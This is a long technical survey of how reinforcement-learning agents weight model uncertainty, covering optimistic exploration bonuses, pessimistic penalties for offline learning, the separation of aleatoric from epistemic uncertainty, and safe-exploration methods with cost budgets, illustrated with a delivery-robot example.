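With one value function per model, QU-SAC's penalty raised the average score by more than 20 points. Many methods instead train two value functions and use the lower prediction, which is itself a form of pessimism. With that precaution, the version with λ = 0 scored 70.7 and QU-SAC's penalty added nothing on average. Learning from these datasets evidently required some caution, which either a negative λ or the lower of two predictions could provide.

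Luis and colleagues also changed other settings between the two uses. Offline, they trained the policy on equal parts of recorded and imagined data, lengthened the imagined rollouts from 5 steps to 15, enlarged the policy network and cut its learning rate to a tenth. They trained the dynamics models once at the start, whereas the exploring agent retrained them every 250 steps.

The reported experiments compared each sign with λ = 0, but none reversed the signs. They show that a bonus can help an agent find rare rewards and that a penalty can help it learn from a fixed dataset, but not how much harm the wrong sign would do in either case. The arguments for each sign suggest that the harm could be considerable.

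### Optimistic and cautious parts of one agent

An agent can treat ensemble disagreement differently in different roles. Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, train two policies on the same ensemble. Each of the ensemble's five members predicts dynamics, reward and value, which together give an estimate of a policy's return. An acquisition policy, which collects the data, maximises the mean of these estimates plus λ times their standard deviation. An evaluation policy maximises the mean alone. The method, called LOVE, starts with λ at zero and raises it by 0.001 per episode, to about 0.3 after 300 episodes.

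LOVE measures disagreement about returns, so it ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the task. A delivery robot whose models make different predictions about how a curtain will move, but all predict that the curtain won't affect deliveries, gets no bonus for watching it.

Seyde and colleagues compared LOVE with a neutral version that kept λ at zero. On a task that rewarded only successfully balancing a pole on a cart, LOVE scored 631 and the neutral version 192. On a pendulum task, the scores were 641 and 639. The pendulum started each episode in a random position, so even an agent that didn't explore on purpose often came across the reward. In a maze with no reward, the neutral agent could learn to predict zero everywhere and stay in its enclosure, while LOVE found the narrow way out.

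Seyde and colleagues write that a negative λ would turn the same formula into an objective for safe interaction, but their main experiments use only zero and positive values. Having a separate evaluation policy doesn't make training safer either. It keeps the finished wheeled robot from being drawn to unfamiliar staircases, but during training the robot follows the acquisition policy, which is drawn to them.

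*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) combines an optimistic policy with a pessimistic one. Its agent has two value functions, or critics, and trains its main policy on a lower estimate of value to guard against overestimation. The lower of two predictions is always one standard deviation below their mean. For example, predictions of 4 and 8 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Taking the lower of two critics is therefore the same as setting the disagreement weight to −1, as *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) points out.

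A policy trained on the lower estimate can get stuck at a false peak in that estimate, because it keeps choosing actions near the peak and collects no data elsewhere that would correct the mistake. Adding random noise to its actions helps only slowly, because noise is equally likely to push the agent towards actions it has already tried and towards ones it hasn't. Optimistic Actor-Critic collects data with a second policy, which shifts each action in the direction that increases an upper estimate of value. The new data correct the critics, so the main policy can leave the false peak.

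The two policies can't differ too much, because the main policy learns from data the exploring policy collects. If the exploring policy always takes the stairs, its data contain little about the lift that the main policy would take. Optimistic Actor-Critic limits the distance between the policies. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* removes this limit so that the agent can explore more freely, and corrects the main policy's training for the mismatch in the data.

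*SUNRISE* (2020) uses an ensemble of agents, each with its own policy and value function. At each step, every policy proposes an action, and the system carries out the one with the highest mean value plus λ times the standard deviation. This optimistic rule can therefore select only actions that at least one policy already favours.

SUNRISE applies caution when it trains the value functions. These learn from targets that are themselves partly predictions, so an error in one state can spread to others. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) explains that SUNRISE weights each target according to the ensemble's uncertainty about it. Suppose the members' average value for the storeroom is 8 but their predictions vary widely. SUNRISE still trains towards 8, but more slowly, whereas a negative λ would train towards a lower number,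 treating the storeroom as worse because its value is uncertain.

All three methods choose actions optimistically during learning. They apply caution to the agent's beliefs or to what its designers eventually deploy, so that caution does little to protect a robot that could break during training.

### Changing the sign when the robot starts work

A robot that has learned from logs could keep a negative λ until its first day of deliveries and then switch to a positive one. Luis and colleagues mention a 2023 method that follows this pattern. It uses pessimistic value estimates offline and SUNRISE online, with the same base algorithm in both phases.

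An abrupt switch changes the robot's behaviour before any new data arrive. In the example with three actions, C scores 5.7 and B scores 2.7 at λ = −1, but C scores 6.3 and B scores 7.3 at λ = +1, so the robot would change from C to B. In a real building, the bonus would also be largest in the places furthest from anything in the logs. A robot that had avoided the basement stairs all winter might drive straight to them on the first morning after the switch, relying on models trained without any data from there.

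Changing the sign is also harder in some algorithms than in others. QU-SAC applies λ only when it trains the policy, so its value functions contain no penalty and a new λ takes effect as soon as the policy adapts. MOPO subtracts its penalty from the reward, so a value function trained on those rewards assigns low values to unfamiliar places and to every route that leads there. If the designers reverse the sign, those low values remain until the agent relearns them. An agent that uses the lower of two critics' estimates also keeps that form of pessimism, which offsets part of the new bonus.

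Designers could raise λ gradually. In the example, the robot would keep choosing C until λ passed about 0.51. Meanwhile, the ensemble would train on data from the robot's ordinary deliveries, so the ensemble's models should at least agree about the surrounding corridors by the time the bonus drew the robot away from C. Raising λ gradually gives people time to notice where the robot is heading, but it doesn't make the stairs any safer.

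The penalty can also stay in place after the switch. A 2026 paper on UBP2, a planning method described below, cites earlier work on adapting a world model to a real robot. In that work, the planner kept penalizing plans with high but uncertain predicted returns during online learning, to limit the damage from predictions outside the data. This presumably slows learning about unfamiliar places.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

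The sign can also depend on whether people are still answering questions. In preference-based reinforcement learning, nobody writes down a reward function. People look at pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and say which one they prefer, and a model learns rewards that explain their answers. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

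where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the clips. If these are 3 and 2, the probability is 73%.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use ensembles for the reward, the dynamics and the value, and all three receive a positive sign. The agent plans several steps ahead and chooses the plan that maximises

sum over steps of (reward + λᵣ × reward uncertainty + λ_d × dynamics uncertainty) + value of the final state + λ_q × value uncertainty

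with later terms discounted. A fourth positive sign appears in the choice of questions. The system scores a pair of clips by the average predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip, plus the spread of that probability across the reward models, and asks about the pairs with the highest scores.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer, with simulated answers based on the true reward. Its success rate averaged 76.1% over training, compared with 62.6% for a version with ordinary questions and no uncertainty bonuses. RUNE, an existing method that rewards disagreement among reward models and has no dynamics model, averaged 60.8%.

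UBP2 also changes its setting by phase. It adds the bonuses only while it can still request comparisons. After the last comparison, a learned policy replaces the planner, and disagreement no longer counts for or against an action.

Nabail and colleagues also reversed the sign at test time, so that the planner avoided uncertain plans. The success rate fell from 77.7% to 30.8% for opening a drawer, from 86.2% to 51.0% for pressing the button on a coffee machine, and from 36.4% to 6.4% for sweeping an object into a hole. For opening a tap, it fell only from 89.5% to 85.9%. They suspect UBP2's uncertainty is useful for exploration but not a reliable measure of risk.

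The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the sign. UBP2 is normally evaluated by running the learned policy, but the reversed version used the planner, so two things changed at once. Nabail and colleagues report no planner with the weights at zero for comparison. The weights had also adapted to exploration. Since the test counted only successes, it shows that this penalty reduced successes but not whether it prevented any accidents.

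The same reasoning should apply to language models trained on rewards learned from human comparisons. While people are still comparing answers, a bonus for disagreement among reward models would lead the language model to produce answers that are informative to compare. Once the comparisons end, the reward models are fixed and the problem resembles offline learning. A language model that optimises hard against them will tend to produce answers that they score too highly, and a bonus for disagreement would make this more likely.

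### Weights that depend on the task

The best setting can vary between tasks even when everything else stays the same. Nabail and colleagues removed UBP2's bonuses one at a time, with these success rates:

| Bonus removed | Open door | Sweep object | Hammer nail | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 36.4 | 29.9 | 76.1 |
| Reward uncertainty | 84.5 | 38.9 | 22.4 | 75.5 |
| Dynamics uncertainty | 58.5 | 29.3 | 12.4 | 69.8 |
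| Value uncertainty | 78.8 | 4.0 | 38.2 | 74.3 |

The full method had the highest average, but on eight of the ten tasks at least one version with fewer bonuses beat it. Removing the bonus for value uncertainty nearly eliminated success at sweeping but improved hammering. Some of this variation is probably chance, because there were as few as five runs per version and results differed widely between runs.

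UBP2 adjusts its weights automatically by comparing the uncertainty of the actions its current policy chooses with that of the actions chosen by a slowly updated copy of the policy. The weight rises when the current policy's actions are less uncertain and falls when they are more uncertain. The adjustment formula contains the logarithm of the weight λ, which is defined only for positive numbers, so the tuning can make the bonus very small but can never turn it into a penalty.

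To let the agent choose the sign as well, a designer could treat λ = −1, 0 and +1 as three actions in a bandit problem. The agent would use one setting per episode and come to favour those that produced higher returns. But a trip to the unexplored basement might bring no reward that day and save time every day afterwards. Scoring each setting only by the return of the episode that used it would leave out this benefit and undervalue the positive sign. The agent would also have to try every setting several times to compare them, including one that sends the robot down the stairs.

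### What the setting stands in for

An adjustable λ lets designers express a choice of sign, but it doesn't tell them which sign to choose. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, derives the positive sign from a goal, which is to minimise regret over many episodes of learning. His agent uses an exponential utility that is always risk-seeking. For a normally distributed value with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is

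μ + σ²/(2τ)

where a smaller τ means more optimism. The score also includes τ times the entropy H of the agent's choice of action, so a large τ isn't free.

Training is a game in which one player adjusts the policy to maximize the optimistic score and the other adjusts τ to minimize it. O'Donoghue assumes that, whatever the value of τ, the best achievable optimistic score is never below the expected value of the best policy. The lowest such score is then the tightest upper limit on what the agent could achieve, and he shows that the solution of the game also limits regret. In the simplest case, a single decision with equal uncertainty about every action, the second player would set τ to σ/√(2H). The bonus is then σ√(2H), which is proportional to the standard deviation and disappears as the agent learns.

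The designer no longer has to choose λ, but the sign is still fixed because the proof needs an upper bound on value. The argument for pessimism with fixed data similarly needs a lower bound. In both cases, the sign follows from what the agent is trying to guarantee and whether its actions produce new data.

A small calculation shows where a bonus can come from even without any taste for risk. Suppose each trip through the corridor is worth 6. Half of the ensemble members value a shortcut at 2 and half at 8, so its mean value is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, and a single trip would settle the question. A robot with N trips left can earn 6N by always using the corridor. If it tries the shortcut once and then keeps to the better route, it can expect

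5 + 7(N − 1)

because the better route is worth 8 or 6 with equal probability. Trying the shortcut is therefore worthwhile if more than two trips remain. A rule that adds λ times the standard deviation gives the right answer if λ is (N − 1)/3, which is 33 with a hundred trips left, 1 with four and zero on the last.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis point out that an ideal agent would work out the value of information in this way for every possible course of learning, but that the calculation is generally intractable. A positive λ is a substitute that takes much less computation. A single fixed value is unlikely to suit every task, because the right value depends on how often the agent will be able to use what it learns.

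This calculation never produces a negative λ. With one trip left, the robot compares 5 with 6 and takes the corridor. A penalty needs some other justification, such as a planner's tendency to select options whose value its models overestimate, or damage that outlasts the trip. If the bad version of the shortcut also destroyed the robot, it would lose all its later deliveries, and having many trips left would become a reason to avoid the shortcut.

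## Seeking lack of knowledge while avoiding randomness

The delivery robot may be unable to predict how long a corridor will take to cross because it has never been there (epistemic uncertainty) or because crowds fill the corridor at random (aleatoric uncertainty). In *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2022) propose optimism about the first and pessimism about the second. On this view, exploration and caution conflict mainly because a single measure of uncertainty combines the two. An agent that measures them separately can receive a bonus for epistemic uncertainty and a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty.

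### Separate weights for the two uncertainties

The proposal draws on a decomposition by Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. Instead of an ensemble they use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights W instead of one fixed set. It predicts an outcome y from an input x as

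y = f(x, z; W) + ε

where z is a random number drawn afresh for every prediction and ε is ordinary measurement noise. Because z passes through the network, the model can represent noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, such as a lift that stops at either the first floor or the third.

The aleatoric part is the variation in the prediction that remains when W is fixed, which comes from z and ε. The epistemic part is the variation from changing W, which plays the same role as switching between ensemble members. Depeweg and colleagues measure both parts with entropies or variances, using the same formulas as for ensembles.

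They first used the epistemic part to choose new training data. In a simulated system with complicated noise, they compared requesting the inputs with the most epistemic uncertainty to requesting those with the most total uncertainty. After 150 rounds, the first rule scored 1.18 on test data and the second scored 0.57 (higher is better). On another problem, where both kinds of uncertainty rose in the same places, the two rules did about equally well.

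For an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, Depeweg and colleagues turned the epistemic part into a penalty. The agent minimises its expected cost plus, for each step,

√(wₑ² × epistemic variance of the cost + wₐ² × aleatoric variance of the cost)

If the epistemic standard deviation is 3 and the aleatoric one is 4, the penalty is 5 when both weights are 1, 3 when wₑ = 1 and wₐ = 0, and 4 when wₑ = 0 and wₐ = 1. Because the formula squares the weights, even a negative weight can't turn either uncertainty into a bonus.

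The reason for penalising the epistemic part is close to the argument for MOPO. If the true weights are a random draw from the network's distribution, the epistemic variance at each step equals the expected squared difference between the model's expected cost and the real one. The penalty therefore keeps the policy where the model's predictions are likely to be accurate.

The best weights depended on the task. On a simulated industrial plant, after about 20 steps, a policy trained with no penalty did much worse than the model predicted. Penalizing only the epistemic part gave the best trade-off between cost and model error, and adding a noise penalty made the results worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best policies had a noise weight of 7.5, which Depeweg and colleagues attribute to the strong effect of turbulence on cost. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent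 Variables* (2017) proposes a criterion that counts epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty as risk, almost the reverse of what Vlastelica and colleagues recommend.

### RAZER's three terms

Vlastelica and colleagues call their method RAZER, short for risk-averse zero-order trajectory optimisation, and in 2023 they retitled the paper *Mind the Uncertainty*. RAZER extends the planner of Chua and colleagues, whose ensemble members each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. To predict where a plan leads, the planner simulates many copies of the agent, called particles. At every step, each particle moves to a state drawn at random from one member's prediction. The original planner picks the plan with the lowest average task cost over its particles, and RAZER adds three terms to that cost:

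1. The noise penalty is wₐ times the sum over steps of √(average variance that the members predict).
2. The disagreement bonus subtracts wₑ times the sum over steps of √(variance of the members' means + variance of their predicted variances).
3. The safety cost is a large fixed amount for every step at which the predicted probability of a safety violation exceeds a threshold δ.

The bonus therefore also includes disagreement about how noisy the outcome is. For the safety penalty, the designer specifies forbidden ranges of states, such as positions beyond the edge of the stairs. RAZER then fits a bell curve to the particles at each step and calculates how much of the curve falls in those ranges.

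Predictions made from different particles are unsuitable for measuring disagreement, because noise spreads the particles out. Suppose all five members are identical and predict that the robot will move one metre forward and slip sideways at random, with a standard deviation of half a metre. After one step, the particles are scattered across the corridor. If each member made its next prediction from a different particle, the predictions would differ by about half a metre, even though the members agree completely.

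RAZER therefore also feeds each member's mean prediction forward, without random draws, and measures disagreement along these mean paths. Identical members then predict identical paths, so the disagreement is zero. But the mean path can miss places the robot might reach. If a gust could push the robot into either of two side corridors, the mean path may run into the wall between them, and the bonus would leave out any disagreement about the corridors.

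The noise penalty applies to any randomness in the state, even if it is harmless. A curtain that flutters unpredictably increases a plan's penalty even if it never delays a delivery. Depeweg and colleagues avoid this by measuring noise in the cost instead of the state. Vlastelica and colleagues concede that penalizing noise in the state is questionable, but they assume that noisy places are hard to control, and they want measurements that stay valid when the task changes.

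### BridgeMaze and the safety tests

Vlastelica and colleagues designed a simulated task called BridgeMaze to study the two uncertainties separately. A cube must cross lava from one platform to another by one of three bridges. The upper bridge has walls and is the safest but longest route. The lower one is shorter and has no walls. The middle one is the shortest, but strong winds blow across it at random and can push the cube off.

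The agent learned its models from scratch, alternating between collecting five episodes and retraining the ensemble. Without the bonus, it found a way over the lower bridge and kept using it, so it stopped seeing new states. With the bonus, it also explored the other bridges, and a larger wₑ led to wider coverage across five runs per setting. Disagreement about the windy bridge should fade once the ensemble members have learned how variable the wind is, so randomness alone should not keep drawing the agent back there. The coverage results don't measure how often the cube fell into the lava, which would matter for a real robot.

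Vlastelica and colleagues then tested the noise penalty over 50 runs, using a model trained on data collected with the bonus. The original planner succeeded 58% of the time. It sometimes took the middle bridge and fell because all the particles it had sampled made it across. The noise penalty uses the variance that the ensemble members predict, so it doesn't depend on whether a sampled particle falls. It raised the success rate to as much as 96%. When the penalty was too large, the agent moved so slowly that its reward dropped.

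The bonus and the penalty thus took effect in different phases, as in the methods that change the sign of λ after exploration. BridgeMaze shows that a model built through exploration can support cautious planning later, but not how an agent behaves when a plan receives both a large bonus and a large noise penalty.

In another test, a robot arm had to carry a box across a table while random noise loosened its grip until just before the target. With the noise penalty, the arm slid the box along the table and lifted it only where its grip was reliable. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of runs, even with considerable noise. This test used noisy copies of the true simulator in place of learned models, so there was no model disagreement and the agent's noise estimates were exact. The result therefore supports the penalty only when the noise estimates are right.

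Vlastelica and colleagues tested the safety penalty in two ways. First, a four-legged robot with noise in its movements had to lean towards a target without entering the space around a fragile object. It almost always stayed out of that space but tracked the target less accurately. This test also used the true simulator rather than a learned model. Second, they trained models from scratch for a simulated running cheetah, with noise added at high speeds and a low ceiling. RAZER hit the ceiling far less often than the original planner, which applied the same penalty but only when individual particles broke the limit. The evidence that the method works with learned models comes from the cheetah and BridgeMaze, and none of the four tests involved a physical robot.

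### An unknown cliff

RAZER's safety cost counts uncertainty from every source, so epistemic disagreement earns a bonus and also raises the estimated danger. Suppose a plan ends near the stairs. On average the members predict that the robot will stop one metre short of the edge, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the members agree, the probability of going over the edge is about 0.04%. If their means also differ, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the combined standard deviation is

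√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres

and the probability rises to 2.3%. With δ at 1%, the safety cost applies only in the second case, where the plan also earns the larger bonus. At this distance from the edge, the bonus can attract the robot to plans with a disagreement of up to about 0.31 metres, and beyond that the safety cost overrides it.

Vlastelica and colleagues intend the safety cost to work this way, and write that separating the two uncertainties there is "neither required nor desirable". Their agent is therefore optimistic about what it doesn't know, except near limits the designer has set, where it is pessimistic. If nobody has marked the stairs as forbidden, disagreement about them only adds an exploration bonus.

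An agent's uncertainty about a cliff it has never seen is epistemic, because one look would reveal the cliff. Falling off it isn't random, so the noise penalty may give no warning before or after the agent learns that the cliff is there, even though the possibility of a cliff is a good reason to slow down.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows how ignoring epistemic uncertainty can be dangerous. A simulated car can take a safe detour or a shortcut across three hazardous cells, where it crashes in about 27% of drives. The shortcut is better on average, but both agents judge a route by its worst outcomes. One agent uses the single crash probability that best fits a fixed dataset. The other uses a set of probabilities that are plausible given the data, called a credal set.

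The first agent took the shortcut when the dataset contained too few crossings of the hazardous cells. If the cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time, so a dataset with five crossings of each has about a one in five chance of containing no crashes. The best-fitting crash probability is then zero, so the agent sees no risk to avoid, even though it is risk-averse. The second agent always avoided the shortcut, at first because the crash probability was uncertain and later because it was known to be high.

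An agent that gets a bonus for epistemic uncertainty and a penalty only for known noise might do the reverse of what safety requires. It would seek out a hazard while it was unfamiliar, and start avoiding it after enough crashes had shown how random the outcome was. This is acceptable in BridgeMaze, because falling into simulated lava does no damage. The car in the comparison had only a fixed dataset and couldn't have learned anything from the shortcut before it had to drive.

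Separating lack of knowledge from randomness stops an exploring agent from chasing noise, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should seek or avoid what it could learn. Depeweg and colleagues did both with the same quantity, seeking it when they could request new data and penalising it when the data were fixed. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) makes the choice explicit. Its agent adjusts each action's value for uncertainty about the dynamics alone, using a chosen quantile of the values that its beliefs allow. The adjustment is an exploration bonus when the quantile is near the top and a penalty when it is near the bottom.

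Penalising the aleatoric part is not always right either. If the robot makes thousands of deliveries and only the average time matters, it should use a crowded corridor whenever that is faster on average. On the industrial plant, the noise penalty only made results worse.

### Whether ensembles can separate the two

Giving the two uncertainties opposite signs also makes measurement errors more harmful. If the epistemic estimate includes some noise, the agent gets a bonus for that noise, and if the aleatoric estimate includes some ignorance, the agent avoids places it should explore.

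Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty overlap heavily in practice. They tested twelve methods, including deep ensembles, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45.

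De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is a poor test of whether the two uncertainties have been separated. If ambiguous photographs are also unfamiliar, accurate estimates of both uncertainties will be high for the same photographs. De Jong and colleagues instead change one uncertainty at a time. They vary the amount of training data, which should affect only the epistemic estimate, and then randomly swap labels, which should affect only the aleatoric one.

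An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet passed half of this test. Its epistemic estimate had almost no correlation (0.015) with the errors caused by swapped labels. But its aleatoric estimate, which should not depend on the amount of data, had a correlation of magnitude 0.947 with the errors caused by scarce data. In tests on a smaller image collection, the aleatoric estimates were lower when the models had less data. If dynamics models behave the same way, an agent will underestimate the wind on a bridge it has seldom crossed, and the noise penalty there will be too small.

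De Jong and colleagues got these results by using entropies to split an ensemble's uncertainty. They also tested a split based on the variance of the members' means, similar to the one in RAZER, which did worse. Its epistemic estimate rose with the label noise, with a correlation above 0.725. This is consistent with the earlier point that members disagree about noisy outcomes until they have seen enough samples. When de Jong and colleagues used entropies again but started all members from the same pretrained network, the two estimates were almost fully mixed.

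All these tests used classification, but a dynamics model usually predicts continuous quantities. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) covers both. It found that ensembles separated the two uncertainties better than the other methods it tested, but the estimates still affected each other. De Jong and colleagues also caution that they measured averages over whole datasets, so a good result doesn't guarantee a correct split for any single input, which a planner needs at each step of each plan.

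An ensemble can even misclassify all of its epistemic uncertainty as randomness. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* tests this on a version of its hidden-bit example in which the label at the unvisited input matches the bit 90% of the time. Eight small networks were trained on many simulated versions of the problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 by the end, although the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 throughout. Every network had learned the same sensible prediction, a 50% chance of either label, so the ensemble attributed all the uncertainty to randomness.

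RAZER's ensemble members train on one growing dataset instead of many simulated problems, so they may not converge in this way. If they did, and all predicted a 50% chance that the unseen basement door was open, the robot would get no bonus for looking at the door and a penalty for going near it.

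## Optimism about reward and pessimism about safety limits

RAZER rewards disagreement in most places but treats it as danger near the limits that designers have marked. Research on safe exploration, which studies how an agent can learn without doing harm, generalizes this approach. The agent predicts a plan's reward and harm, and disagreement raises both predictions. This encourages the agent to try unfamiliar plans, but only those where even a bad outcome would be tolerable.

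### A budget for harm

The rule needs a measure of harm that is separate from the reward, and researchers call this measure the cost. The delivery robot's designers might set a cost of 1 for each collision. The agent then looks for the policy that solves

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the safety budget, the largest expected total of cost that a policy may incur. If the designers subtracted collisions from the reward instead, enough deliveries would make up for any number of them. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give this as a reason for keeping the two apart. With a budget of 10, a policy that causes 11 collisions fails however much it earns.

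The budget limits the average cost per episode. Suppose a fall down the stairs has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost. The expected cost is then the probability of a fall, and a budget of 0.01 allows an average of one fall per hundred episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the others meets a budget of 10. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work stricter limits that would hold for particular states with high probability.

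An agent that doesn't know the true dynamics can calculate a policy's expected cost under each model that still fits its data. The safe set consists of the policies that meet the budget even under the worst of these models. A harmless policy can fall outside the set if one plausible model predicts that it will exceed the budget.

Suppose five ensemble members predict the reward and cost of three routes, and the budget is 10.

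| Route | Predicted rewards | Predicted costs | Average reward | Average cost | Highest reward | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6 | 2 |
| Storeroom | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 9 | 8 |
| Stairs | 4, 7, 10, 12, 15 | 1, 2, 4, 9, 20 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 15 | 20 |

An agent that uses the averages takes the stairs, because their average cost is within the budget. An agent that is pessimistic about both reward and cost takes the corridor and learns nothing new. An agent that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost explores the storeroom, which might give a reward of 9 and costs at most 8. It avoids the stairs because one ensemble member predicts a cost of twice the budget.

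### Why the safe set has to grow

The best policy may lie outside the safe set at first. To reach it, the agent has to collect data that rule out the worst models, so that more policies qualify as safe. Optimism about reward doesn't do this by itself, because an optimistic agent goes where the reward might be high, and the data that would enlarge the safe set may have to come from somewhere else. *ACTSAFE* (As et al., 2024) explains this problem and credits the point to Sui and colleagues, who published the SafeOpt method in 2015.

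Suppose a robot chooses its cruising speed and must keep its cost within a budget of 10. Speeds up to 1 metre per second are known to be safe, and the worst plausible model predicts a cost of 9 at that speed. The cost is also known to rise by at most 6 for each additional metre per second, so the guaranteed safe limit is about 1.17 metres per second, where the worst-case cost reaches 10. If more trips at 1 metre per second lowered the worst-case cost there to 7, the limit would rise to 1.5 metres per second.

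Now suppose that the number of deliveries per hour peaks at a speed of 0.8, falls around 1 because the robot keeps arriving just as the automatic doors close, and reaches a higher peak at 1.4. An agent that is optimistic only about reward tries a speed of 1, finds it worse than 0.8 and goes back. It collects little further data at 1, so the worst case there stays near 9 and the agent cannot move on to 1.4. It needs a reason to drive at 1 even though it earns less there.

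The ActSafe paper states the rule for growth in the same form. A new policy joins the safe set if some policy already in it satisfies

worst-case cost of the old policy + largest possible difference in cost between the two ≤ d

The difference depends on how far apart the two policies' actions are and how quickly costs and dynamics can change. Keeping an explicit list of safe policies is practical only for policies with a few parameters, such as simple feedback controllers. Most later work tries to get the same growth without the list.

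### Optimism to offset the penalty

In a problem with few states and actions, the agent can measure its uncertainty by counting visits, without an ensemble. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, use margins of error that shrink roughly with the square root of the number of visits. Their algorithm plans with these two quantities at every step:

cost = estimated cost + m + H × p

reward = estimated reward + (3H × m + H² × p) / (d − b)

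Here H is the number of steps in an episode, m is the margin on the estimated rewards and costs, and p is the margin on the dynamics. The term b is the expected cost of a baseline policy that the designers know to be safe. With H = 10, d = 5 and b = 1, each unit of uncertainty about the dynamics adds 10 to the cost and 25 to the reward.

DOPE is also optimistic about the dynamics, choosing its policy together with the most favourable dynamics that the margins allow. An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, had only the reward bonus and the cost penalty. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, the penalty discouraged exploration so strongly that the agent kept using its baseline policy for long stretches. Allowing favourable dynamics lets more policies pass the cost test, so the agent stops using the baseline policy sooner.

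The agent now also checks its budget under favourable dynamics, but the penalty compensates for this optimism. Bura and colleagues prove that a policy's true cost can exceed its cost under the chosen dynamics by at most the expected total of H × p, and the agent has already added that amount.

With a probability of at least 1 − 5δ, where the designers choose δ, every policy that DOPE uses meets the budget. With the same probability, its regret over K episodes grows at most in proportion to

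S × H³ × √(A × K) / (d − b)

apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. This bound is lower than the one for OptPess-LP by a factor of √S.

The guarantee also requires running the baseline policy for many episodes first, because the margins may initially be so wide that no policy passes the test. The number of baseline episodes grows with S²AH⁴/(d − b)². In one test problem, an agent chooses between a fast and a slow connection for a media player whose buffer holds up to 20 packets. The problem has 21 states (S), two actions (A) and ten steps per episode (H), and the formula gives about 550,000 episodes before constants and logarithms.

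Bura and colleagues averaged 20 runs on this problem and on one with only three states. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the budget in either. On the media player, DOPE's regret eventually slowed to square-root growth, while OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a constant rate. Neither test shows how the method would perform on camera images, where the agent rarely sees the same state twice and so can't rely on visit counts.

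### The highest of five estimates

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes LAMBDA, a method that applies optimism about reward and pessimism about safety limits to image-based tasks. Training an ensemble of large world models takes a lot of memory and computing, so LAMBDA trains only one. It fits a normal distribution to the weights the model passes through during training, then draws five sets of weights from that distribution to use as ensemble members.

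The agent simulates the same policy from the same state under all five sampled models. It then takes the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates, as in the table of routes. These can come from different models, so the agent may plan as if the stairs were both as rewarding as one model predicts and as dangerous as another does. To keep the policy within the budget, the algorithm applies a penalty to cost and increases the penalty's weight for as long as the estimated cost exceeds the budget.

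Taking the highest of five estimates is only moderately cautious. If the true dynamics were one more independent draw from the same distribution, the true cost would exceed all five estimates one time in six.

The experiments used six tasks from Safety Gym, in which simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box without hitting obstacles. The safety limit was 25 units of cost per episode of 1,000 steps. Of the methods compared, only LAMBDA met the limit on all six tasks at the end of training. It trained for one or two million steps, whereas the methods without a world model trained for 10 million, or 100 million for a four-legged robot. LAMBDA failed to learn the box-pushing task, possibly because the box blocked too much of the robot's view.

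Caution reduced reward only slightly in these tests. On three of the tasks, a version without the budget got no more reward than LAMBDA. LAMBDA also found safer and better policies than a version that averaged the five models.

But an agent can meet the budget at the end of training and still be unsafe during it. LAMBDA started from random actions, and its cost per step over all of training was similar to that of the older methods. The LAMBDA paper leaves open how an agent could satisfy its constraints while it learns.

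### Seeking uncertainty inside the safe set

ActSafe encourages the agent to visit the edge of the safe set. In the first phase, the agent ignores the task and chooses the safe policy whose path has the most model uncertainty. The robot would keep returning to a speed of 1 metre per second for as long as its models disagreed there. As the disagreement shrinks, more policies qualify as safe, and the agent continues its search among them. In the second phase, the agent pursues the task reward while staying within the safe set.

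The paper proves that, with high probability, the agent meets its budget in every episode. After enough episodes, it also comes within a chosen distance ε of the best policy the safe set can grow to include. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, bell-curve noise, a calibrated model and at least one policy that is safe from the start. The required number of episodes can be very large. Halving ε multiplies that number by at least 4, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by at least 64.

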